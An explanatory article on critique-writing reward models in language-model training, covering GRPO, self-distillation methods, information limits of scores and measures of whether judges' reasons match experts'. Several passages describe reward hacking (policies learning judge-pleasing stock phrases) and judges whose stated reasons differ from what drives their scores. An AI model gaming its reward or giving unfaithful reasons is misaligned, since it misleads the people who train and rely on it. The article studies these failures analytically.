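# When a reward model explains itself in words, does the policy learn the explanation or the score?

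## How a judge's words and score are produced, and how each can reach the policy

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing writing. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or safe, so in a second phase the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. For arithmetic or computer code, the grader can be a fixed rule that checks whether the final answer matches the correct one or the program passes its tests. No such rule exists for medical advice or essays, so developers increasingly use a second language model as the grader. Many of these graders now write an assessment of the answer before scoring it.

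In the simplest set-up, the grader's comments never reach the model being trained. Whether the model still ends up acting on them depends on how the grader produces its words and its score, and on which of the two enters the training update.

### Policies, reward models and scores

Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, splits the arrangement into three parts: a language model that produces outputs, a reward model that evaluates them, and a learning strategy that uses the evaluations to change the language model. The learning strategy that matters most here is reinforcement learning, which is organised trial and error. The language model in training, which goes by the name *policy*, samples an answer to a prompt. The reward model gives the answer a score. An update then shifts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become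 more probable and low-scoring ones less. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, write the aim in one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,R(x,y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and R(x, y) is the score. The goal of training is to find the policy whose answers score highest on average.

The classic reward model learns its scores from human comparisons. People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better one, and the model learns to score the preferred answer y⁺ above the rejected answer y⁻. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, links the scores to the choice:

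$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the favourite, and a lead of two points raises that chance to about 88 per cent. The reward model gives each answer a single number. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, object that such a number is hard to interpret and leaves much of the underlying model's language ability unused.

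### Judges that write before they score

The remedy was to let the reward model write. A *generative reward model* produces text about an answer and ends with a score or a choice. *Judge* is the general word for any model that grades a policy's answers, and the *critique* is its written assessment. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen along with blood pressure tablets, and the policy replies that this is fine. A judge might write:

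> The reply is clear and polite. But the right answer depends on which tablets the user takes, since ibuprofen can weaken several blood pressure medicines and strain the kidneys. The reply includes no question about the tablets and no mention of these risks. Score: 3 out of 10.

Unlike the score of 3, the critique contains a reason that applies well beyond ibuprofen: when the answer depends on a fact the user left out, a response should ask for that fact or lay out the cases.

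In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model pick the less harmful of two replies according to a written principle, and in one variant they told it to reason step by step first. A conventional reward model learned from the resulting labels, and the policy learned from that model's scores, so the reasoning could reach the policy only through the labels and then the scores. In *Critique-Out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) had the reward model itself write a critique and then predict a numerical score with the critique as part of its input. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two answers, accuracy rose by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 for one with 70 billion.

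Such a judge can produce a number in several ways. Ankner's judge has a separate numerical output. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge in Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), instead writes a whole number from 1 to 10 into its critique, and a simple extraction step reads it off. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a format in which the judge sees two answers and ends its critique with a *verdict*, a choice between A and B. The reward can also be the probability that the judge assigns to the label it prefers, a method that Zang and colleagues call classic.

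The judge samples its text, so it can write a different critique and give a different score each time it evaluates the same answer. Liu and colleagues use this variation by adding up the scores from several evaluations, which gives finer gradations than a single score out of ten.

In the reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training, the judge gets a reward of +1 when its scores rank the correct answer first and −1 when they don't. The accuracy of its critique affects the reward only through those scores. Yu and colleagues likewise start by keeping only the practice critiques whose score agrees with the human preference, though they then refine the text of those critiques. This kind of training can allow *spurious correctness*, where the verdict is right but the reasons don't match the ones human experts gave. Liu and colleagues saw something like this when they told the judge in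 advance which answer was best. It sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

Large production runs now include judges that write critiques. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a family of large open models, dropped single-number reward models. For tasks that a rule can't check, it uses a generative judge with written grading rubrics, and the policy itself also serves as the judge.

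### How scores change the policy

A common way to turn scores into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares the policy's answers with one another. The policy samples a group of G answers to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), the reward model scores each, and the *advantage* of answer i is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

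$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero when a group's scores are nearly equal.

If four answers to the ibuprofen question score 3, 5, 8 and 8, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.1, so their advantages are −1.41, −0.47, +0.94 and +0.94. Each answer's advantage applies to every one of its tokens. In the answer that scored 3, the polite opening praised in the critique gets the same −1.41 as the careless advice. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. To keep the update from overshooting, training caps how much a single round can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes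 the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

When all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Some teams leave out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the score minus the mean. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) do this in their comparisons in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

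### Four routes from the critique to the policy

The formula for the advantage doesn't use the critique, so the simplest option is to discard it. In *score-only training*, the extraction step keeps the 3 for GRPO and drops the sentences about blood pressure medicines. The critique can still matter, because writing it may change the judge's score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained by judges that think first with policies trained by judges that only answer. When the judge is separate from the policy, any effect of the thinking has to pass through the scores. *DeepSeek-V4* mostly uses score-only training, since its specialist models train with GRPO. But its judge and policy are one network, and reinforcement learning also trains the judging, so learning to evaluate answers directly changes the weights that write them.

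Everything else counts as *text-fed training*, in which the critique enters the policy's context, its training targets or its token-level signal.

One way for a critique to reach the policy is to have the policy revise its answer with the critique in view, then train it on the revision alone. The first stage of Constitutional AI worked like this. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The model then criticises its own reply as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and writes a new reply that advises against the idea on those grounds. The training data pair the user's request with the new reply and leave out the first reply and the criticism. The model thus learns to give the revised kind of answer on its first attempt.

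The policy can learn from the critique by this route only through what the critique changed in the revision, which may be little. When Bai's team skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, small models' revisions were more harmful than with a critique, but large models showed no noticeable difference. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet the revisions were still generally an improvement. A better revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique's content caused the improvement. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a reinforcement-learning version that weights each revision by how far its score exceeds that of the average first attempt.

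Another route leaves the original answer as it stands and uses the critique to grade it token by token. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method of Hübotter and colleagues, runs the policy twice over the same text. On the first pass it sees only the question x. On the second it also sees the feedback f, and in that role it acts as its own teacher. The advantage of each token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

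$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If a token had a probability of 0.6 before the feedback and 0.06 after it, its advantage is about −2.3. A token whose probability doesn't change gets an advantage of zero. In the paper's small demonstration, the question asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes one that runs up to and including n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The second pass differs from the first only at the few tokens where the mistake is, even though nobody supplied a corrected program. GRPO would have given every token in the function the same advantage. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes this as a mismatch of granularity, because the policy updates token by token but a single outcome score gives every token equal credit.

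The SDPO advantage does not include a score. The feedback can be a computer's error message or a judge's critique. *MulFeRL* (2026) runs SDPO on critiques from GPT-4o, with a slowly updated copy of the policy as the teacher. In the original SDPO method, if another attempt at the same question succeeded, the teacher receives that correct solution instead of the written feedback. Some of what the policy learns therefore comes from worked answers, which makes the original results harder to interpret as evidence about critiques.

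The remaining route makes the critique itself a training target. Given the question and its own answer, the policy has to predict what the judge wrote. Song and colleagues call this feedback modeling and add it to ordinary reinforcement learning as a second objective, with the loss

$$-\log \pi(c\mid x,y)$$

for a critique c. A policy that does well at this can write the judge's critique of the ibuprofen answer. It doesn't follow that it will write a better answer about ibuprofen. The prediction task never shows it one, and any benefit has to arrive indirectly, through internal representations that criticising and answering share.

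### Three things the policy may have learned

If scores rise during training on the ibuprofen question and thousands like it, the policy could have changed in at least three ways.

The policy may have *internalised the reason*, meaning that it acts on the reason in new cases with no critique present. It would then detect when an answer depends on something the user left out, whatever the subject.

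The policy may have learned the score, in the sense that its answers have shifted towards the kinds that scored well in training. Those answers may be better. On medicines, the policy now names the drugs that make a difference, because answers that did so scored higher than others in their group. But the habit is tied to features that accompanied high scores, and how far it extends beyond medicines is unknown.

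The policy may instead have learned wording that the judge scores highly. The high-scoring answers tended to contain phrases such as "this depends on your circumstances", and those phrases raised the score on their own. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. Bai and colleagues found a mild case in 2022. Their over-trained models included boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in their replies to most hostile prompts.

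All three policies look alike on the training prompts because each raises the score. New questions can distinguish them, and so can a *reference judge*, a stronger judge not used in training. The predictions for the ibuprofen example are as follows.

| What the policy learned | Asked whether vinegar is safe for cleaning a kitchen worktop | Asked how many days a leap year has | Marks from a reference judge on questions about medicines |
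|---|---|---|---|
| The reason | Asks what the worktop is made of, or warns that vinegar damages marble | 366 | Rise |
| The score | Hard to predict; may well just answer yes | 366 | Rise, as far as the two judges value the same features |
| The wording | "This depends on your circumstances", with no mention of marble | 366, possibly with the same phrase in front | Stay flat or fall |

The rows describe extremes rather than separate categories, because real policies can be mixtures. A policy may apply a reason successfully to questions about worktops but not to questions about tax returns. The route also doesn't determine what the policy learns. A policy that trains on revised answers can pick up a stock phrase from them, and a policy that receives only scores could in principle learn the habit repeatedly recommended in the critiques.

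The stated reason and the score separate most sharply when a judge's critiques lack *faithfulness*, meaning that the reasons it states are not the ones that produced its score. If the ibuprofen judge writes about missing facts but actually scores answers by length, a policy that learned the score will write long answers about worktops. One that learned the stated reason will ask about the marble, in a single line if that is enough, and will keep doing so even when this lowers its score.

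## What a score can carry from the explanation behind it

### When two judges train the same policy

In score-only training, two judges whose scores agree train the same policy, even if their critiques are completely different. Score-only training is the usual practice with generative reward models, according to *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025).

For an answer y to a prompt x, the judge samples a critique c and then a score s, which may depend on c. Training uses only s, and the chance of each score is a sum over every critique the judge might have written:

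$$q(s\mid x,y)=\sum_{c} q(c\mid x,y)\,q(s\mid x,y,c)$$

Each round of GRPO computes new weights from the old weights, the sampled answers and their scores, so it uses nothing from the judge except the scores. If two judges have the same score distribution q(s | x, y) for every answer the policy can produce, and training starts from the same weights, then each combination of answers and scores has the same probability under both judges, and so does each possible set of new weights. The next round starts from those weights, so the same argument applies to every later round. Two runs will still differ by chance, as they would with a single judge, but no number of repeated runs would reveal which judge did the scoring.

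The result assumes that the judge is a separate network and stays fixed during training. It doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V4, whose policy is also its judge, or to any pipeline that uses the critiques to filter answers before the update. The phrase "every answer the policy can produce" is also a strict requirement, because it includes answers that the policy reaches only after thousands of updates.

### How many bits a score holds

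Most pairs of judges score some answers differently, and the policy can then learn something from the scores about which judge it has. Each score carries little information. A whole-number score from 0 to 9 carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, and reaches that maximum only if all ten values are equally likely. A judge that gives 7 half the time and 8 the other half supplies one bit per answer.

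The formal argument appears in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of a cheap fine-tuning method. A basic policy-gradient update G is the product of two things: the direction in weight space that makes the sampled answer more probable, and the advantage A. The direction depends on the answer and the policy, so only A can contain news about the unknown reward function R. Hence

$$I(G;R\mid \text{history})\le H(A)$$

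The information that the update gives about R is at most the entropy of the advantage, which is at most the logarithm of the number of values the advantage can take. Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary training text holds around one bit per token. At that rate, a sixty-token critique holds about 60 bits.

GRPO computes advantages from the scores of a whole group of answers, but eight scores from 0 to 9 carry at most 26.6 bits in total, and the formula discards some of that. *GDPO* (2026) points out that two answers scoring 0 and 1 get the same pair of advantages as two scoring 0 and 2, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 for the first pair and ±1 for the second. Adding up scores for separate criteria loses more information. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that standard GRPO can't distinguish answers with the same weighted total,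 so an accurate but cold reply and a warm but inaccurate one may get the same advantage.

Developers can get more information from a judge by using the probabilities it assigns to each score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of an 8, and gives another a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of a 4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the probability-weighted means are 7.4 and 5.8. A weighted mean can fall anywhere on the scale, so the limit of 3.3 bits doesn't apply to it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes-or-no verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it, and *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes many of the inconsistencies between judges' scores and their comparisons to the same kind of loss. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), Wang, Zhang and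 Choi found that the weighted mean picked the better answer more accurately than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

It is less clear whether finer scores train better policies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that mark each criterion true or false with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 ratings reduced ties between answers in all eight training settings but produced the better policy in only 10 of 16 comparisons.

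The limit also applies per answer, and training uses many answers. One of the Thinking Machines runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits even at one bit per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, adds that these few bits have a large effect because they all concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to it. The essay assumes that the reward measures the right thing, but when a judge gives the reward, the bits concern whatever the judge scores.

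So a low bit rate doesn't prevent a policy from learning a judge's reasons over a long training run. The equivalence result is a harder obstacle, because if two reasons lead to the same scores on everything the policy writes, scoring more of its answers won't distinguish them.

### Eight answers and two judges

Real cases tend to fall between full agreement and clear separation. Suppose a user describes an awful day at work and the policy samples eight replies. Three are empathetic and use bullet points, one is only empathetic, one only uses bullet points, and three have neither feature. One judge gives a point for empathy, and another gives a point for bullet points even though its critiques praise empathy. Under either judge, four replies score 1 and four score 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 and every advantage is +1 or −1.

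| Replies | Number | Advantage if the judge rewards empathy | Advantage if the judge rewards bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic and bulleted | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Neither | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Only empathetic | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Only bulleted | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Six of the eight replies get the same advantage from both judges. The four bulleted replies average +1 under the judge that rewards bullets and +0.5 under the judge that rewards empathy, so the update still favours bullets when the judge gives no points for them.

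The reverse case, in which the judge rewards bullets but its critiques cite empathy, matters more for anyone who reads critiques. The four empathetic replies average +0.5 under this judge, so the policy will probably become more empathetic at first. Someone who compared its replies with the critiques could easily conclude that it had learned the stated reason.

The two judges score only the two mixed replies differently. If the features varied independently, with two replies of each kind, bulleted replies would average zero under the judge that rewards empathy. If only one reply in a hundred had one feature without the other, a group of eight would contain such a reply about 8 per cent of the time. If the policy never wrote one, the two judges would train it identically. How much of a judge's reason reaches the policy therefore depends on the variety of the policy's own answers as well as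 on the judge. A finer scale wouldn't help here, because the features would still appear together.

### How writing the reasons changes the score

Asking a judge to write a critique before scoring can change q(s | x, y), the distribution of scores it gives response y to prompt x, for better or worse. The critique can therefore affect training even if the policy never receives it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with a weaker and a stronger judge. The judge wrote its critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and a much larger model graded the finished policies. Putting the critique after the verdict gave the best result in 12 of 16 settings. In one science test with the weaker judge, the policy scored 0.302 when the critique came first, 0.340 with no critique and 0.346 when the critique came last. With the stronger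 judge, the same policy's three results were within 0.002 of one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes an inaccurate critique and then bases its verdict on it.

A language model writes from left to right, so a critique that follows the verdict can't have influenced it. Any advantage of a verdict followed by a critique over a bare verdict must come from the different instructions or from chance, and many of the gaps are small. The experiment does support the claim that reasoning before the verdict can make a weak judge's scores less useful.

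Wang and colleagues found a related drawback. Judges that wrote an explanation before scoring had narrower score distributions, which leave less information for a probability-weighted score to capture. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of its weighted scores from 72.7 to 79.3 per cent. However, smaller judges often needed the explanation when choosing directly between two answers.

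The best argument for written reasons is that they may help a judge score unfamiliar answers. As training goes on, the policy writes answers unlike those it started with. A judge that relies on a surface feature will keep rewarding that feature after it stops indicating quality, while a judge that works through the content may detect this. Two judges can therefore agree on the policy's early answers and disagree on later ones, which is one way that judges with equal accuracy on a fixed test can train different policies.

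*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two models that predict how well a policy's answer will turn out, one that writes out its reasoning and one that outputs only a number. The reasoning model's error was modestly lower on the kind of mathematics problems both had trained on, and less than half the other model's on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems. This is indirect evidence about judges, because these models forecast results and don't judge finished answers. Judges could plausibly gain the same advantage from writing out their reasoning, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

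### Why passing on the words can still lower the reward

If scores lose so much, the natural fix is to give the policy the critique, which in theory can bring an exponential gain. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps with |S| options at each step. Its measure of difficulty is roughly the number of attempts the learner can make while still learning something new about the reward from each one.

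| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows in proportion to | With 4 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct | \|S\|^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | \|S\| × L | 40 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 4 |
| All the correct steps | a constant | 1 |

The theory assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the feedback is unbiased and that the true explanation is among those the learner considers. The learner in the theory also continues to have access to the feedback, whereas a policy must act without it after training. Methods such as SDPO are meant to "compile away" the need for it, as Song and colleagues put it.

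In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove that a small step towards a better teacher can lower a policy's reward. The teacher is the same policy with feedback in context. They accept the main premise of self-distillation, that this teacher earns a higher average reward than the policy alone.

SDPO's basic objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities that averages over the policy's own answers. For an idealised step of small size η, the policy's average reward J changes as follows:

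$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})=J(\pi)-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left(r(y),\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right)+O(\eta^2)$$

Here π_T is the teacher and r(y) is the reward for answer y. The logarithm is positive for answers that the policy gives more often than the teacher does. If those answers tend to have high rewards, the covariance is positive and the policy's average reward falls. The teacher's average reward doesn't appear in the formula.

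The proof uses a case with only three possible answers. For the ibuprofen question, the excellent answer could ask which tablets the user takes, the mediocre one could recommend checking with a pharmacist, and the bad one could tell the user not to worry. The rewards and the first two columns of probabilities below come from the paper. The last two columns are calculated from its formulas with a step size of 0.1.

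| Answer | Reward | Policy alone | Policy with feedback (teacher) | After a reverse-KL step | After a forward cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0628 | 0.0750 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.3857 | 0.4100 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.5515 | 0.5150 |
| **Average reward** | | **0.275** | **0.325** | **0.256** | **0.280** |

The teacher is better on average because it gives the excellent answer six times as often as the policy does. But the largest mismatch is on the mediocre answer, which the teacher gives only a ninth as often, so the reverse-KL step lowers that answer's probability the most. About 80 per cent of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, which the policy already gives often, and only 20 per cent goes to the excellent one.

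The example concerns a single step. If the teacher stayed frozen and the policy kept training until it matched the teacher exactly, the average reward would end at 0.325. In SDPO the teacher is a copy of the policy and changes with it, so the policy has no fixed target. The general theorem also covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative that Hübotter and colleagues adopted because it made training more stable.

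Agrawal and colleagues identify a second weakness. SDPO compares policy and teacher at each token but ignores how an early token leads to later disagreement. In their two-step example, the policy first chooses among *a*, *b* and *c*, and only *a* leads to a position where it can't match the teacher. The token-by-token update leaves the probability of each first choice at 1/3. An update that counts later mismatch lowers the probability of *a* to 1/5 and raises that of *b* to 2/5. Since *b* is the rewarded choice, the reward rises from 1/3 to 2/5. The example shows only that ignoring later mismatch can lead to lower reward, because if *a* were the rewarded choice, the fuller update would reduce the reward to 1/5.

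Their remedy, DistIL, adapts DAgger, a classic method in which an expert advises a learner in the situations the learner gets itself into. DistIL replaces the reverse-KL objective with forward cross-entropy, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, and it passes later disagreement back to earlier tokens. To first order, an idealised step now moves the policy straight towards the teacher:

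$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})=J(\pi)+\eta\,\Delta+O(\eta^2)$$

Δ is the teacher's lead in average reward. In the three-answer case it is 0.05, so a step of 0.1 adds 0.005. The proof assumes that the mix of partial answers the policy encounters stays fixed and that the policy's weights can represent the move towards the teacher. If a misleading critique makes the teacher worse than the policy, Δ is negative and the formula predicts a loss.

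DistIL usually scored highest in experiments. On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1 per cent after five hours of training with DistIL, against 73.0 for SDPO and 71.1 for the better of two versions of GRPO. On programming problems it solved 48.2 per cent, against 46.7 and 40.5. On mathematics problems so hard that the starting model never solved them, GRPO had no differences in score to learn from, so it didn't improve. DistIL, with reference solutions as feedback, raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 50.3 to 55.3 per cent on the AIME25 competition, while the next-best method, OPSD, reached 51.5. OPSD used forward KL in that experiment, which gives the same token-level update as forward cross-entropy when the teacher is fixed, so the change of objective can't explain the gap.

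The feedback in these experiments was the model's own correct answers, program output or reference solutions, never a judge's critique. The programming result also has a weakness, because DistIL's test follows the SDPO set-up, which evaluates a model on new test cases for problems it has already trained on. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified this weakness in SDPO's set-up and held out whole problems instead. 200 steps of GRPO then raised three models' scores by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered all three scores by 0.5 to 9.9 points. They didn't test DistIL.

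Adhinarta and colleagues also work out what kind of teacher would be safe. When an answer is either right or wrong, the ideal teacher multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and keeps the proportions among wrong answers the same. Reducing either form of KL to that teacher moves the policy in exactly the direction that raises expected reward. Real teachers didn't do this in tests on Qwen3 models. On new problems, the updates from SDPO and OPSD matched that direction less well than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it.

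Models that search for information can also learn little from a better teacher. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026), the teacher was a copy of the model with successful attempts in its context. It was often stronger than the policy, yet the policy's success rate stayed near zero for much of training. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports modest gains from a feedback-conditioned teacher alone and proposes also training the model to predict the feedback.

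## How often a judge's critique disagrees with its score or with human reasons

The theoretical case for written feedback assumes that the feedback is right. Before training a policy, researchers can use fixed data to measure two ways a judge's critique can fail that assumption. The critique may contradict the score, as when a judge criticizes the ibuprofen reply for never asking which tablets the user takes but gives it 9 out of 10. Or the score may be right but the critique may not give the reason a pharmacist would, as when the judge rightly gives the reply 3 but criticizes only its casual tone.

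Readers can spot a contradiction between a judge's critique and its score from the judge's output alone, but to find reasons the critique missed, they need a record of what human experts thought. Most work on this question uses HelpSteer3, an open dataset in which expert annotators compared two responses to a request and explained their preference.

### Matching a judge's reasons to the experts' reasons

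*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, introduced *rationale consistency*, the share of expert annotators' reasons that a judge also gives. The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, divided equally among general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. They used GPT-5 to split the annotators' comments into single reasons, with instructions to keep specific faults that were evident in the responses, merge duplicates, and drop vague remarks and points on which the annotators conflicted. Each comparison in the final set has three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4. The researchers checked 93 of these lists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

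The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. For the test, every judge must supply a list of the same length, such as five reasons. A second model then compares the two lists. It gives human reason i and judge's reason j a match score s_ij from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same point with the same evidence and 0 means that the judge missed the point, contradicted it or made it too vaguely. Each reason can be matched only once, so a judge can't use one broad remark to claim several human reasons. The measure takes the pairing π with the highest total, divides by the number of human reasons, and averages over all N comparisons:

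$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

In one comparison, the request is for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with a "count limit 100" and the message that users should play their game in advance to relieve stress. Response A has four adverts with hashtags. Response B has three shorter ones, labelled in a heading as under 100 characters. The experts preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini.

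| Experts' reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, and B does | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts | Missed | Missed |
| A's adverts exceed 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| **Rationale consistency** | **0 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

On length, o3-mini credited B because its heading promised brevity, whereas o3 gave the approximate lengths of A's adverts. It also praised B's emoji and clear labels. A response that only promised to be short could presumably have won the same credit from o3-mini, so this kind of reason is risky in a judge used to train policies.

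Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on the 1,000 comparisons. Accuracy was mostly between 76 and 82 per cent, but the models differed much more in rationale consistency. The best reached only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50 per cent lower than o3 despite similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency. All 19 models predate 2026, so current ones may do better.

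The researchers call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. The results show only that the judges' lists differ from the experts' lists, and give no evidence of such a plan.

Some of that difference may not come from mistakes by the judges. The advertising request doesn't specify whether the limit of 100 applies to characters or words. Response A has about 65 words, so it complies if the limit applies to words, and the experts' third reason no longer holds. GPT-5 was also instructed to keep only faults, so a judge's sound reason for praising a response may have nothing to match. And a list of five reasons can't recover all seven of the experts'. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60 per cent of a judge's reasons are wrong. A higher score also doesn't guarantee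 that the remaining reasons are true, because the formula has no penalty for false ones.

The choice of matching model seems to matter less. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced a weaker Qwen model as the matcher, the judges' average scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). This makes it unlikely that the gap between o3 and o3-mini is an artifact of one matcher, though both matchers could make the same errors. The ranking of judges also stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.85) on 207 creative-writing comparisons that a different group of annotators explained.

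### Correct verdicts with unmatched critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another Alibaba study, reports that 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques. The study counts a critique as flawed when its main arguments overlap too little with those of the human critique, and this count does not include a check on whether the critique contradicts the verdict. The rate is 26.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but two other judges exceed the reported range, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.6 per cent and a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters at 44.2 per cent.

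In one of their examples, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both factually correct and prefers A because it is better structured. The human critic also prefers A, but because B contains historical errors. On mathematics problems, by contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning. A solver is unlikely to guess the right number, while a judge choosing at random between two responses is right half the time.

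Their overlap measure is the F1 score, which here equals twice the number of matching arguments divided by the total number of arguments in the two critiques. Unlike rationale consistency, it penalises a judge for extra arguments. If the human gives two core arguments and the judge gives those two plus five others, the overlap is 4/9, or 0.44. In the version *EnGRICH* uses, an overlap of 0.5 or less counts as unreliable, so this critique would fail even though it includes both of the human's arguments. The matcher's instructions to set minor points aside reduce the problem.

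To test the measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand for whether each correctly identified the responses' problems, regardless of whether it resembled the human critique. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the matcher, the overlap measure's result matched the label in 45 cases. When Gemini assessed the critiques directly, without seeing the human version, its judgement matched the label in only 36. This is evidence that most critiques that don't match the human one are poor, not just different. But with a sample of 49, the measure's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 97 per cent.

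### Verdict-only training makes the reasons worse

Judges often learn from rewards that depend only on the verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that this training lowered rationale consistency from 25 to 21 per cent on HelpSteer3, and from 24 to 17 per cent on creative writing. The judge's reasons also became vaguer, and the share that cited specific evidence fell from about 94 per cent to about 45 per cent. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent, and reasons concerned only with style rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

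Their remedy multiplies a reward for the reasons by a reward for the verdict:

$$R_{\text{final}}=R_{\text{rationale}}\times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The verdict's reward is 1 if it agrees with the human preference and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for the reasons is average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match human ones come earlier in the judge's list. At each matching reason, the formula calculates the fraction of the judge's reasons so far that match. It then adds these fractions and divides the sum by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons, a judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its two matches come fourth and fifth, it gets 0.16. If the verdict is wrong, the reward for the reasons is also zero.

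This training raised rationale consistency from 25 per cent beforehand to 37 per cent afterwards on HelpSteer3, a test that used the same kind of data as the training. On creative writing the increase was much smaller, from 23.9 to 25.3 per cent, though verdict-only training had caused a clear fall there. The larger judge was also more accurate than with verdict-only training, scoring 87.1 rather than 84.9 per cent on RM-Bench and 82.0 rather than 75.7 per cent on JudgeBench, two demanding tests for judges.

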